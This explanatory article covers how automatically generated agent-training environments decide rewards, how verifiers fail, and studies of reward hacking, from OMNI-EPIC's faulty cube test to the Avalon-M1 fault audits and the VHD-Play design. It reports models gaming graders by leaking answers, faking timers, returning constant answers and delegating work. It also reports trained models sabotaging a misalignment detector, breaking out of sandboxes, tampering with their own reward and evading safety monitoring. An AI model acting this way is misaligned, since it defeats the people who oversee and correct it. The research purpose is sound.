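# Hack-resistant rewards and certified task success in automatically generated training environments

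## How generated environments decide what to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. This takes a great many practice tasks, and language models now write many of them. Every task needs a rule that decides whether the agent did it. That rule is the training algorithm's only source of information about the task's purpose, so faults in the rule lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

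The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action. The environment is the program in which the policy acts. It consists of a task, a state that the actions change, and a rule that assigns rewards. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines the state as the interaction history and an action as a stretch of text, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call.

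Learning comes from comparing rollouts of the same task. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), for example, kept 16 rollouts of each task and credited each with its reward minus the group's average. Training then made actions from above-average rollouts more likely and actions from below-average ones less likely. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, the comparison yields nothing to learn from.

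The verifier is the part of the environment that judges from a rollout whether, or how well, the agent did the task. It may be a few lines of code, a set of tests or another model acting as a judge. When the verifier's test differs from the intended task, training teaches the agent to pass the test. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes Xiaomi's language model, uses the usual name for the result, reward hacking, in which the agent earns high rewards by exploiting the environment or the evaluation and training then reinforces the habit.

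### A shop's stock for 30 days

An invented task makes this concrete. An agent runs the stock of a small shop for 30 simulated days. Each morning it sees what is on the shelves, the prices and a forecast of demand, and it decides how much to order. Customers buy what they can find during the day, and in the evening the shop pays for storing whatever is left. At the end of the month the environment pays the agent according to profit:

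profit = sum over 30 days of (p × sold − c × ordered − h × left over − K on any day with an order)

Here p is the selling price of a unit, c its purchase cost, h the cost of storing it overnight and K a fixed delivery fee. The agent has to balance these without knowing tomorrow's demand. A large order on day 3 saves delivery fees, but some of the units may still be incurring storage costs on day 20.

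The verifier only has to calculate a profit, but that calculation needs a source of sales figures and a rule for valuing the goods left unsold on day 30. If the rule values them at the selling price, an agent can show a large profit by filling the storeroom on the last evening, without ever selling that stock.

Generators already produce tasks of this kind. Shen and colleagues give an example set at a fictional hardware distribution centre in Shenzhen, with three products and six days. One truck carries at most six units a day, placing any order costs 37.69, and the forecasts shown to the agent may be misleading. The agent can use a turn to reveal the true demand for one product. A simple default policy makes 22.74 over the six days and the best possible plan makes 45.01, which gives a rough idea of how much skill can add.

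### OMNI and the search for tasks worth learning

The idea of having a model invent both the task and its test came from research on open-ended generation, which aims to keep producing new and learnable tasks without a fixed list or an end point. The difficulty was that an agent can keep learning trivial variations forever, and earlier attempts to define "interesting" by a formula tended to produce agents that satisfied the formula but did little that was interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it had absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from human writing.

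The first test used a fixed list of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The list held 15 tasks classed as interesting, 90 dull repeats such as "collect N wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An agent that drew tasks at random learned 4 of them. One that favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing learned 55, and one that also used GPT-3 to filter out boring tasks learned 82.

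A game with a fixed list of tasks can have fixed success rules. Zhang and colleagues then moved to a simulated kitchen with no limit on the possible tasks, so nobody could write the rules in advance. They had GPT-4 write each task together with its test, a sequence of states that the kitchen had to pass through. Reaching the last state earned a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for each step taken. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, while two baselines that used randomly generated tasks learned 2 and 0.

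In one of the printed examples, "Slice the potato with the knife", GPT-4's test requires that the potato be visible, then that the knife be visible, then that the potato be sliced. It does not require the knife to do the slicing. The count of 13 learned tasks relies on tests of this kind, so it measures tests passed. Zhang and colleagues warned, citing Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), that training against any model would expose its flaws. They were referring to the model's judgement of what is interesting, but the warning applies equally to its success tests.

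### The OMNI-EPIC loop

The kitchen limited which tasks were possible. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of that limit by having a language model write the code for the simulated world, the reward and the success test. The system keeps an archive of past tasks, which starts with three hand-written descriptions, and repeats six steps.

1. A language model, the task generator, proposes a new task in plain English. Its prompt contains five solved and five failed tasks from the archive and asks for something both learnable and interesting.
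2. The environment generator, also a language model, turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. Another model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and throws it out if it adds nothing interesting.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a simulated R2D2 robot on the task for two million steps. Training starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
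5. A success detector decides whether the trained robot has done the task.
6. Solved tasks enter the archive. A failed task goes back to the environment generator, which may simplify the world or change the reward, and if the robot still fails, the archive records the task as a failure.

The next proposal draws on the larger archive. In the run the paper presents in most detail, robots solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected 1. Claude 3 Opus generated both the tasks and the environments.

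The archive feeds the first and fourth steps, so a wrong verdict in the fifth affects later tasks and training. If the detector wrongly marks a task as solved, the task generator builds on a skill that the robot lacks, and later training may start from a policy that never learned it.

### How OMNI-EPIC wrote its rewards and success tests

Faldor and colleagues wanted a detector that could judge success on any task. They first considered showing snapshots of the robot to a model that reads images, but such models were not accurate enough in preliminary tests. Instead, they had the environment generator also write the detector, as a function named get_success that returns yes or no.

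The success function, get_success, is separate from the reward. The reward is meant to make learning easy, and the prompt specifies "dense reward components that are easy to optimize", which are small rewards at every step for progress such as getting nearer to a target. For the task "run forward", the reward might increase with speed and with leg movements that resemble running, while get_success would only check whether the robot had passed a certain line. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function is less open to reward hacking because the policy never trains on it.

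That argument depends on the two functions failing independently, but in the code in the paper's appendix, they share an error on one task. The robot must push a cube into a target zone with a radius of three metres. The success function has a variable named cube_distance_to_target_zone, but the helper function that computes its value measures the distance from the robot instead. A robot that rolls into the zone without moving the cube would pass. The reward function calls the same helper, so the robot gets reward for approaching the zone and a bonus for every step it spends inside.

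A nearly identical task in the same run uses a different helper and measures the cube correctly. The mistake probably comes from the example environments in the generator's prompt. One of them uses the misused helper in a task about crossing lava to reach a zone, where the robot's own distance is the right thing to measure.

Other tests in the appendix are loose in different ways. In one task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from there onto the top of the wall. The success function accepts any contact between the robot and the wall, so bumping into the side counts as success. A construction-site task requires the robot to pick up debris and carry it to the right bins, although the task generator's prompt rules out such tasks because the robot can't pick up or carry objects. The code counts the first touch as a pick-up. This task comes from a run in which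 no robots trained. The paper does not discuss these lines of code, which are faulty whether or not a robot ever exploited them.

Faldor and colleagues checked the detector against human judgment by showing 50 participants videos of the robot's attempts with the task descriptions. The participants agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the videos had the same mix as the run described above, 16 successes and 6 failures, someone who answered "success" every time would also have agreed with the detector about 73% of the time. The videos may have had a different mix, and people also misjudge videos. But a single agreement rate cannot show whether the detector was mostly too lenient or too strict, and those errors cause very different problems in training.

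### What automation changes

OMNI-EPIC's tasks numbered in the dozens or low hundreds, few enough for a patient reader to go through the code. Newer generators make far more; Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments, at a reported one to three cents each. Faldor and colleagues paid participants 25 cents to judge a video, which took less than a minute, so one such judgement now costs something like ten times as much as making an environment. Finding the fault in the cube task takes closer inspection, because the variable has the right name and the mistake is visible only in the helper function.

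Uninspected output from a generator can be poor. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of model-written websites for training agents, only 48.6% of the raw tasks could be completed within a bounded number of steps. On the remaining tasks, an agent fails whatever it does, so the reward doesn't distinguish the agent's mistakes from the environment's faults. Determining the right answer afterwards is also difficult. According to *AutoGym* (2026), which describes another generator, the two usual methods are costly human annotation and a judging model that can favour an answer for its position or length.

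A generator also tends to repeat its mistakes across tasks, whereas a careless human author spoils only one. If the generator values leftover stock at the selling price in the 30-day shop, it will probably do the same when it writes a bakery or a pharmacy. The policy then encounters the same flaw repeatedly, and filling the storeroom on the last day raises its reward in all of these tasks. Repairing a shared template fixes many tasks at once, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

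Flaws in an environment are harder to notice when the model that writes it is similar to the model being trained. Shen and colleagues found that the model they later trained could also write working environments, although in their system a conventional solver determines the scores. When a model also writes the verifier, it may overlook the same things in testing the verifier as it did in writing it. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers written by language-model agents, includes cases where the agents' own tests tried only solutions that their verifiers already allowed, or never confirmed that any valid solution would pass.

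A shared blind spot can do harm even if the policy cannot think of the loophole, because the policy can still find it by accident during reinforcement learning. The main training run of Shen and colleagues was short, with 34 updates to the model, but it still scored 34,816 rollouts. If even a handful of those exploit the loophole by chance, the reward will reinforce that behavior.

### Certifying a verifier and certifying a completed task

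Suppose the shop's agent reports a profit of 900 and the verifier gives it the full reward. Someone could doubt this result for two different reasons, and evidence that resolves one doubt may not resolve the other.

The first doubt is whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it gives full reward only when the agent has done the task. This has to hold for every rollout the policy might produce, including ones no designer anticipated. Developers need that assurance before training starts, because training will reinforce whatever the verifier rewards. The second doubt is about one rollout that has already happened, and whether these 30 days of orders and sales took place under the rules and add up to 900.

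A verifier can pass a common check and still be wrong in other states. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every verifier to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference end state in which the task is done. OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube test would normally satisfy both conditions, because the robot almost always starts outside the zone and, after pushing the cube to the middle, is beside it and within the three metres. But the test would also return 1 if the robot arrived without the cube. To catch this kind of error, UI-Mate has a separate stage that checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

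A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do the intended task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check by proof that a program meets its written specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

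Conversely, a video can show that a robot pushed the cube into the zone on one occasion, even if the test that graded it was bad. In the shop, a flawless profit formula does not prove a particular month's profit if the agent could write its own sales ledger. To back the figure of 900, the shop's owner would need records of orders, deliveries and sales that came from the environment and that the agent could not change.

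## What counts as genuine success, and how often verifiers get it wrong

A verifier is sound or unsound only relative to something outside it. The owner of the 30-day shop wants a month of profitable trading, and the profit formula is someone's attempt to express that goal in code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a written instruction, a verifier and a reference solution, which is a known correct answer. It calls the verifier hackable if "an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction".

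In symbols, let τ be a rollout, V(τ) its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and G(τ) equal to 1 if the rollout genuinely satisfies the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The task is hackable if

V(τ) = 1 and G(τ) = 0 for at least one rollout τ that the agent can produce.

One successful attack proves that a task is hackable, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that it isn't. Hackability rates measured by attacking tasks are therefore minimums, provided researchers judge the successful attacks correctly, and better attackers will push them up. Whether a task is hackable also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only type an answer has fewer ways to cheat than one that can edit files on the machine where the grading happens.

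G is difficult to determine because no one has a program that computes it. If they did, they would use that program as the verifier. Instead, a person or another language model reads the rollout afterwards and decides whether the work was genuine, so the published rates include that judge's mistakes.

Reward hacking is the broader term, since neither NIST, the US standards institute, nor *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) limits it to full marks. An agent that gets three quarters of the points by giving the same answer to every question falls outside Zhong and colleagues' definition, but training will reinforce that habit too.

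### Failures that are not reward hacks

A low score in the shop may mean that the agent traded badly. For example, it ordered too little, the shelves were empty by day 12, and the verifier reported a small profit. This is a genuine failure, so V and G agree, and the policy learns something true about running a shop.

In a wrong rejection, G(τ) = 1 but V(τ) = 0. For example, an agent might trade well but write its closing report with a comma where the verifier expects a decimal point, so the verifier gives no reward. Training then makes good trading less likely. Wrong rejections can also lead to hacks, because if a verifier rejects all honest work, only cheating can be rewarded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies environments that are impossible to solve without cheating, and those that are vulnerable to cheating, as disproportionately large contributors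 to misaligned behaviour.

An unclear instruction leaves G without a definite value. For example, "Maximise profit over 30 days" does not specify how to value the goods left on day 30. An agent that ends the month with a full storeroom may have interpreted the instruction like a shopkeeper who plans to open again on day 31. Calling that a hack makes little sense until the author has decided what the stock is worth and included that in the instruction.

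A developer can also cheat by training its model on a benchmark's hidden answers, or building the answers into the software around the model, and then publishing the score. This misleads leaderboard readers even if the model does nothing improper during the rollout and the verifier is flawless, so repairing the verifier can't prevent it.

Models sometimes know that they are cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR ruled out misunderstanding as the explanation because the models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. But the training algorithm has no access to what a model understands or intends. It gives the same reward to a rollout that stumbles into a loophole as to one that planned to exploit it, which is a good reason to leave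 intent out of the definition.

### Two cases that strain the definition

Suppose an agent must delete a customer file so that nobody can recover it. Ordinary deletion removes the file's name from the directory but leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. An honest agent overwrites the contents before deleting the file. A verifier that looks for the file afterwards finds no file in either case.

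This task is hackable by the definition, since an ordinary deletion earns full reward without satisfying the instruction. But the final directory alone does not show which of two rollouts was the hack. The verifier could read the raw disk, if the sandbox allows it, which would make the hidden outcome visible. Or it could check a record of the commands the agent ran. That record would reveal an ordinary deletion, but a verifier that accepts only a list of approved commands would reject an agent that overwrote the file by some other sensible method. The potato in OMNI's simulated kitchen posed the same problem, because a sliced potato does not show whether it was cut with the knife.

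Detection methods have the same limit. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three of them on programming tasks: tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. It also compared the results with human review. The judge worked very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. In the case of the deleted file, a judge that saw only the final state would have no evidence to assess, however capable it was.

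The second case involves a kernel, which here means a small program that runs on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a set of such tasks, asks for kernels that are both correct and fast. According to Zhong and colleagues, its verifier compiles the kernel, compares its output with a reference output and then measures the running time. The comparison uses a standard function that allows for rounding. It accepts an output number y when

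|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

where r is the reference number and a and b are tolerances that the verifier's author picks. An agent can gain speed by calculating with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A common 16-bit format keeps about three significant decimal digits where the 32-bit format keeps about seven. If a and b are loose enough, the faster kernel passes.

Whether that is cheating depends on who wanted the kernel. Engineers who train neural networks routinely and deliberately make this trade, while someone calculating a satellite's orbit might consider the same kernel broken. The instruction "correct and fast" is unclear about which standard applies, so whether the kernel passes depends on the tolerances, even though no one has discussed the question. If the instruction had demanded 32-bit accuracy, the 16-bit kernel would be a reward hack, and the loose tolerance would be the fault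 that allowed it.

Zhong and colleagues describe another way to get a fast time on KernelBench, in which the agent tampers with the clock so that the kernel appears to take no time. No reading of the instruction permits this. A useful test is whether the person who wrote the instruction would accept the work after seeing exactly how the agent did it. That person would reject the clock tampering. Two reasonable instruction writers might disagree about the 16-bit kernel, so the instruction needs rewriting before anyone blames the policy.

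### Faults in the Avalon-M1 environments

A large training run described in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clever edge cases are not the main problem in most environments. The run trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organisation, in which one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialist copies. The copies share files and a message board, and all receive the same collective reward. The run used 147 environments, with about 2.2 million tasks in software, science, finance, games and other fields.

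The team audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. A session is one organisation's attempt at a task. They checked rules that should always hold, such as each session having only one final result, and counted the sessions lost to crashes. They searched the logs for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files. They also checked the distribution of scores, because many sessions with exactly the same score usually means that a constant answer earns it. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it actually did.

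This led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Zarov and colleagues sorted the faults by mechanism and counted how many repositories needed at least one fix of each type.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacks** | | |
| Reference leakage | Feedback, metadata or error messages reveal answers, marking criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | The same answer every time, or a copy of the input, earns much of the score | 16 |
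| Delegation | Work that should be written from scratch calls an existing program instead | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The agent can find the solution in files, version history or online, or the grader trusts data that the agent can change | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward rises with the number of tool calls, or passive play earns as much as active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The submission stores answers to the public test inputs | 2 |
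| **Health and grading** | | |
| Session-killing failures | Memory limits, stalled servers or large transfers end the attempt | 49 |
| Repeat submissions | The environment grades the same task more than once | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Wrong references, mistaken units or tests that nobody can pass | 34 |
| Premature endings | An input that earns no grade ends the attempt | 24 |
| Concurrency | Several agents interfere with one another's files or grading | 24 |
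| Hidden results and false positives | Checks block honest work, or the agent cannot see its result | 23 |
| Language-model grader failures | The judge times out or returns no verdict | 11 |
| Task pools | Task lists are unstable or badly ordered, or prompts are empty | 3 |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The six rows for reward hacks alone come to 118, more than the number of repositories. The counts also don't measure severity. A repository that revealed a few test names in an error message counts the same as one where a cheat earned nearly the full score.

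Even so, 60 of the 147 environments (about 41%) had leakage, and most of it came from feedback meant to help the agent. When an agent submits a wrong answer, the environment's explanation of the error contains part of the right answer. In the shop, a message such as "you ordered 12 units for day 9, but demand was 31" would also leak part of the answer if the agent could restart the month with the same customers.

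Delegation is the deleted-file problem on a larger scale. Someone asks for a database written from scratch, and the agent submits a thin wrapper around an existing one. The outputs are all correct, so tests that check only outputs can't detect the substitution.

Most of the lower half of the table concerns rewards that are wrong without anybody cheating. Zarov and colleagues point out that such errors bias training as well as adding noise. A developer can retry or discard a crashed session, but if the environment returns a grade of zero after the crash, training treats the zero as a real result. These false zeros also correlate with particular behaviour. If ambitious attempts run out of memory more often than cautious ones, training steers the policy away from ambitious attempts.

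The study had no comparison run with the faults left in, so it does not establish how much the 305 fixes changed the final model. It is also not a survey of environments in general. Anthropic reports a much lower figure for its own training mix. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks and misconfiguration. Zarov and colleagues counted every fix over a whole run, including small ones, while Anthropic checked environments that had already passed its filters. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so 10% may be too low.

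### How many tasks a determined agent can hack

Those counts come from developers repairing their own environments. Zhong and colleagues instead gave 1,968 public tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told each model to find shortcuts that would pass the verifier without solving the task. The models could not read the verifier's code.

In all, 4,848 rollouts passed. Some were genuine solutions despite the prompt, so a language-model judge sorted the passes and classified 75% as hacks. These hacks covered 323 tasks, 16% of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best known of the five benchmarks, 13 of 89 tasks (15%) were hackable. Many tasks could be hacked in more than one way. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents found three independent ways to fake it.

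The researchers checked by hand the first 49 environments with a supposed hack and found no false positives. If those 49 are typical, up to about 6% of the tasks could still be wrongly listed, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare error. The researchers did not report a similar check of the passes the judge called legitimate, which could include hacks it missed. Since the models also had to attack blind, 16% is more likely to be too low than too high for agents that are trying to cheat. Most ordinary agents don't start out trying to cheat, but an agent in training gets thousands of attempts in which to find the same hole by luck.

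Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied tasks that ask for a repair to existing software. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect repairs, and Rajan ran each project's own tests on them, counting a task as hackable if at least one incorrect repair passed. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 Python projects, 14 of 49 sampled tasks were hackable. The model produced a passing incorrect repair on its first attempt for 9 of these tasks, and in later rounds, after seeing its failures, for the other 5.

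Rajan sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments built from software projects, and allowed one bad repair for each. The test gave a clear result for 16 tasks, and 4 of those were hackable.

Both samples are small. If they were random, the 95% range would run from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench sample came from only two of the twelve projects, so even that wide range understates the uncertainty. G is also open to question. Running the tests proves that they accept a repair, but the evidence that the repair is wrong is mainly that Rajan asked the model for a wrong one. If the model accidentally wrote a valid alternative, it would still add to the count.

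Rajan then asked whether models do better on hackable tasks, using public results from 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For each submission m, the measure was

Δ(m) = pass rate on the 14 hackable tasks − pass rate on the 35 others

The average gap was 25.64 percentage points, much of it because the hackable tasks were easier on the whole. When Rajan compared only tasks that human developers had put in the same difficulty band, the gap fell to 14.14 points (published 95% interval 11.80 to 16.48). The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

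That interval is much narrower than the data justify. For a model that passes about half its tasks, the chance error in comparing 14 tasks with 35 is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over 134 models would shrink this error if each model had attempted different tasks, but they all attempted the same 49. If one of the 14 happens to have an obvious fix, nearly every model will find it, and averaging won't remove the effect of that luck. The narrow interval mostly reflects how similar the models' results are on these particular tasks.

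Difficulty may also explain part of the remaining gap, because the rating sorts tasks into a few broad bands and tasks within each band still vary in difficulty. The "hackable" label may favour easy tasks, since a task gets it only if Claude Sonnet 4 wrote something that passed. Lenient tests accept honest mistakes as well as deliberate hacks. The gap is consistent with Rajan's view that weak tests inflate scores, but it doesn't show how often the submitted models exploited those tests.

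OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found wrong rejections, the opposite error from the one Rajan measured. Rajan cites its main finding as flawed tests in 59.4% of failed tasks. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found this flaw in about 16% of all tasks, not counting any flawed tests among the problems it did not examine. A benchmark can have both errors, and so can a single test suite if it accepts only one way of writing a function and never checks how the function handles unusual input.

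### How often models take the shortcut

The share of hackable tasks is a property of the environments, whereas how often a model exploits those tasks varies greatly from one model to the next.

The main public source of reward-hacking rates for recent models is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. Gray Swan reports the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI: Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra as the lowest rate, 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two accounts differ slightly on the lowest rate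 and on the version of Astra listed, perhaps because they describe the tracker at different times.

The benchmark has 25 scenarios. With one attempt at each, a single hack would give a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated attempts or finer scoring. Repetition makes the rate for each scenario more reliable, but it doesn't make 25 scenarios more representative of the thousands that a generator produces. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% could well depend on which shortcuts Gray Swan chose to include. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the findings, although it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories.

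*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on tasks with several steps and natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby information. Rates of reward hacking ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining. Zhong and colleagues cite a rate of 30.4% for OpenAI's o3 on another set of tasks, RE-Bench. The tasks differ so much that none of these percentages can be applied to a new environment such as the shop.

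Some researchers avoid having to judge G by making honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench alters the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so any solution that passes must have cheated. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used it on models that had first gone through character training, which aims to give a model stable values or rules. The researchers then trained these models on hackable coding tasks, and the character training did not prevent reward hacking. The method gives very clean labels, but it measures what a model does when honest work cannot pass the tests, and Rogero lists among recent findings that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

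### What training on flawed tasks does to a model

A policy trained on a hackable task might learn only one trick, or it might pick up something more general, such as a habit of deceiving people. Two experiments at Anthropic, nine months apart, support different answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues published the first in November 2025, as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in areas the training didn't cover. They gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate the reward and trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat, as they expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned with its developers. When the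 researchers asked it to help write code for their own study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive.

In part of the experiment, training prompts that strictly warned against reward hacks led to much more misalignment, while prompts that allowed them greatly reduced it. The researchers think this is because a model that cheats with permission has no reason to connect cheating with sabotage and lies. If they're right, the harm comes less from the cheating itself than from what it implies about the kind of system that would cheat.

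Later work outside Anthropic has reproduced the effect at least in part. Golechha, Black and Bloom acknowledge the limit in their title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and used a copy of the environment with its loopholes closed as a control. Some of the models had first been trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect them from the wider misalignment. The same message did work in the permission prompts, which gave it as an instruction during training.

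Qi and colleagues carried out the second Anthropic experiment in August 2026. By Anthropic's account, they trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments. Models had hacked some of these during earlier training runs, and quality reviewers had found the rest hackable. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and was willing to do harm to get them. In simulations where another language model invented the results of every tool call, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computers. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before the hacking training and on several public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

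These results resemble those of the first experiment, but the model behaved differently in situations without hacking, benchmarks or grading. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that it was no worse than ordinary Opus in those situations. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. It would do these things only if the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

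The contrast is less sharp than those descriptions suggest. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their model standard safety training based on human feedback. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming, so its misbehaviour also depended on the setting. If Qi and colleagues started from a model that already had strong habits of good conduct in conversation, the hacking training may have left those habits alone and changed only how the model acts on graded tasks. A model with less training in good conduct would have less to keep its behaviour in conversation from changing too.

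The later model may also have understood its cheating differently. Astral Codex Ten guesses that this model treats hacking a grader as serving a good cause, passing its training, and so need not see itself as a villain. This fits the effect of the permission prompts and an earlier finding by Owain Evans and colleagues that training a model to write insecure code made it broadly malicious, but not when the user had a harmless reason for wanting the code. Nobody has tested the explanation on Qi and colleagues' model.

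As Astral Codex Ten understands him, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman thinks a model can hack an automatic grader but only flatter one that applies loose criteria. A model may treat people as the second type of grader, and so misbehave towards them in milder ways.

How far reward hacking spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. When the researchers trained models on examples of hacking, the behavior generalized to other coding problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS family than in the Qwen 3 family. So two Anthropic models with different training histories could easily differ in how far hacking spreads. Testing both starting models with the same flawed environments, prompts and tests could settle whether they do.

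Until someone does that, it would be unwise to assume the hacking will stay inside graded settings, because that depends on which settings the model treats as graded. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks that didn't. Anthropic rolled training back three days, to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments.

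## Fixing the success rule before the environment is written

Many environment generators write a world and a task first, then look for a way to score the agent. EnvScaler, a public system that Shen and colleagues use for comparison, works this way. A language model writes a program with its own data, rules and tools, then a task, and only then a checklist of yes-or-no tests on the final state. The reward is the share of tests that pass. This process does not ensure that the checklist matches the program. If the program lets an agent refund the same order twice and no test covers that, the mismatch remains until somebody finds it.

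The other order begins with a problem that a solver has already solved. The solution fixes the scoring rule, and the environment comes last:

environment first: environment → scoring rule

solution first: solved problem → scoring rule → environment

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues published Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play (VHD-Play), a full system of the second kind. They argue that the same solved problem determines both what happens in the environment and how the agent scores, so nobody has to reconcile the two afterwards.

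### How VHD-Play builds an environment

1. **Sample.** A program draws the numbers for a standard problem from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. For stock control these are the daily demand, prices, storage costs, delivery fee and truck capacity.
2. **Solve.** A conventional solver calculates the best possible profit, u*, for someone who knows all the numbers. For stock control it works backwards. It finds the best order on the last day for every possible stock level, uses those results to find the best order on the day before, and continues to day 1.
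3. **Fix the reference values.** The program also calculates u0, the profit of a default policy that trusts the displayed forecast and never checks it. The reward formula needs only u0 and u*, and no language model has a part in either.
4. **Turn the model into state changes.** Orders now alter the stock, capacity limits block oversized orders, and revenue and costs add up to a final profit. Some problem families have reusable code for this step. For the others, a language model writes it.
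5. **Wrap it in tools.** A language model called the setter receives the numbers and a passage from a real document. It writes a setting, a database, at least ten tools and the agent's instructions. The agent sees only what the tools return. In the Shenzhen warehouse, the forecast for servo motors was 5, 5, 5, 2, 4 and 1, while a probe would have revealed a true demand of 6, 5, 4, 2, 4 and 2.
6. **Admit or reject.** The pipeline runs the code and checks that the default profit is in a sensible range. Where it has a suitable driver, it also replays the solver's plan in the finished environment, and the plan must earn u* to within a small tolerance. Candidates that fail go back to the setter or out of the set.

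The setter got 65.6% of the admitted environments right on the first attempt and averaged 1.41 attempts per environment. Of the 3,300 environments, 2,200 were for training and covered three families of problem: stock control, delivery routing and negotiation. Another 300 tested the trained model on new instances of those families, and 800 tested it on eight families it was not trained on.

### The reward formula

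If u is the profit the agent actually makes, its reward is

r = clip[(u − u0) / (u* − u0)] to the range 0 to 1

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Suppose that in the 30-day shop the default policy makes 200, the best possible plan makes 1,000 and the agent makes 680. Then

r = (680 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 480 / 800 = 0.6

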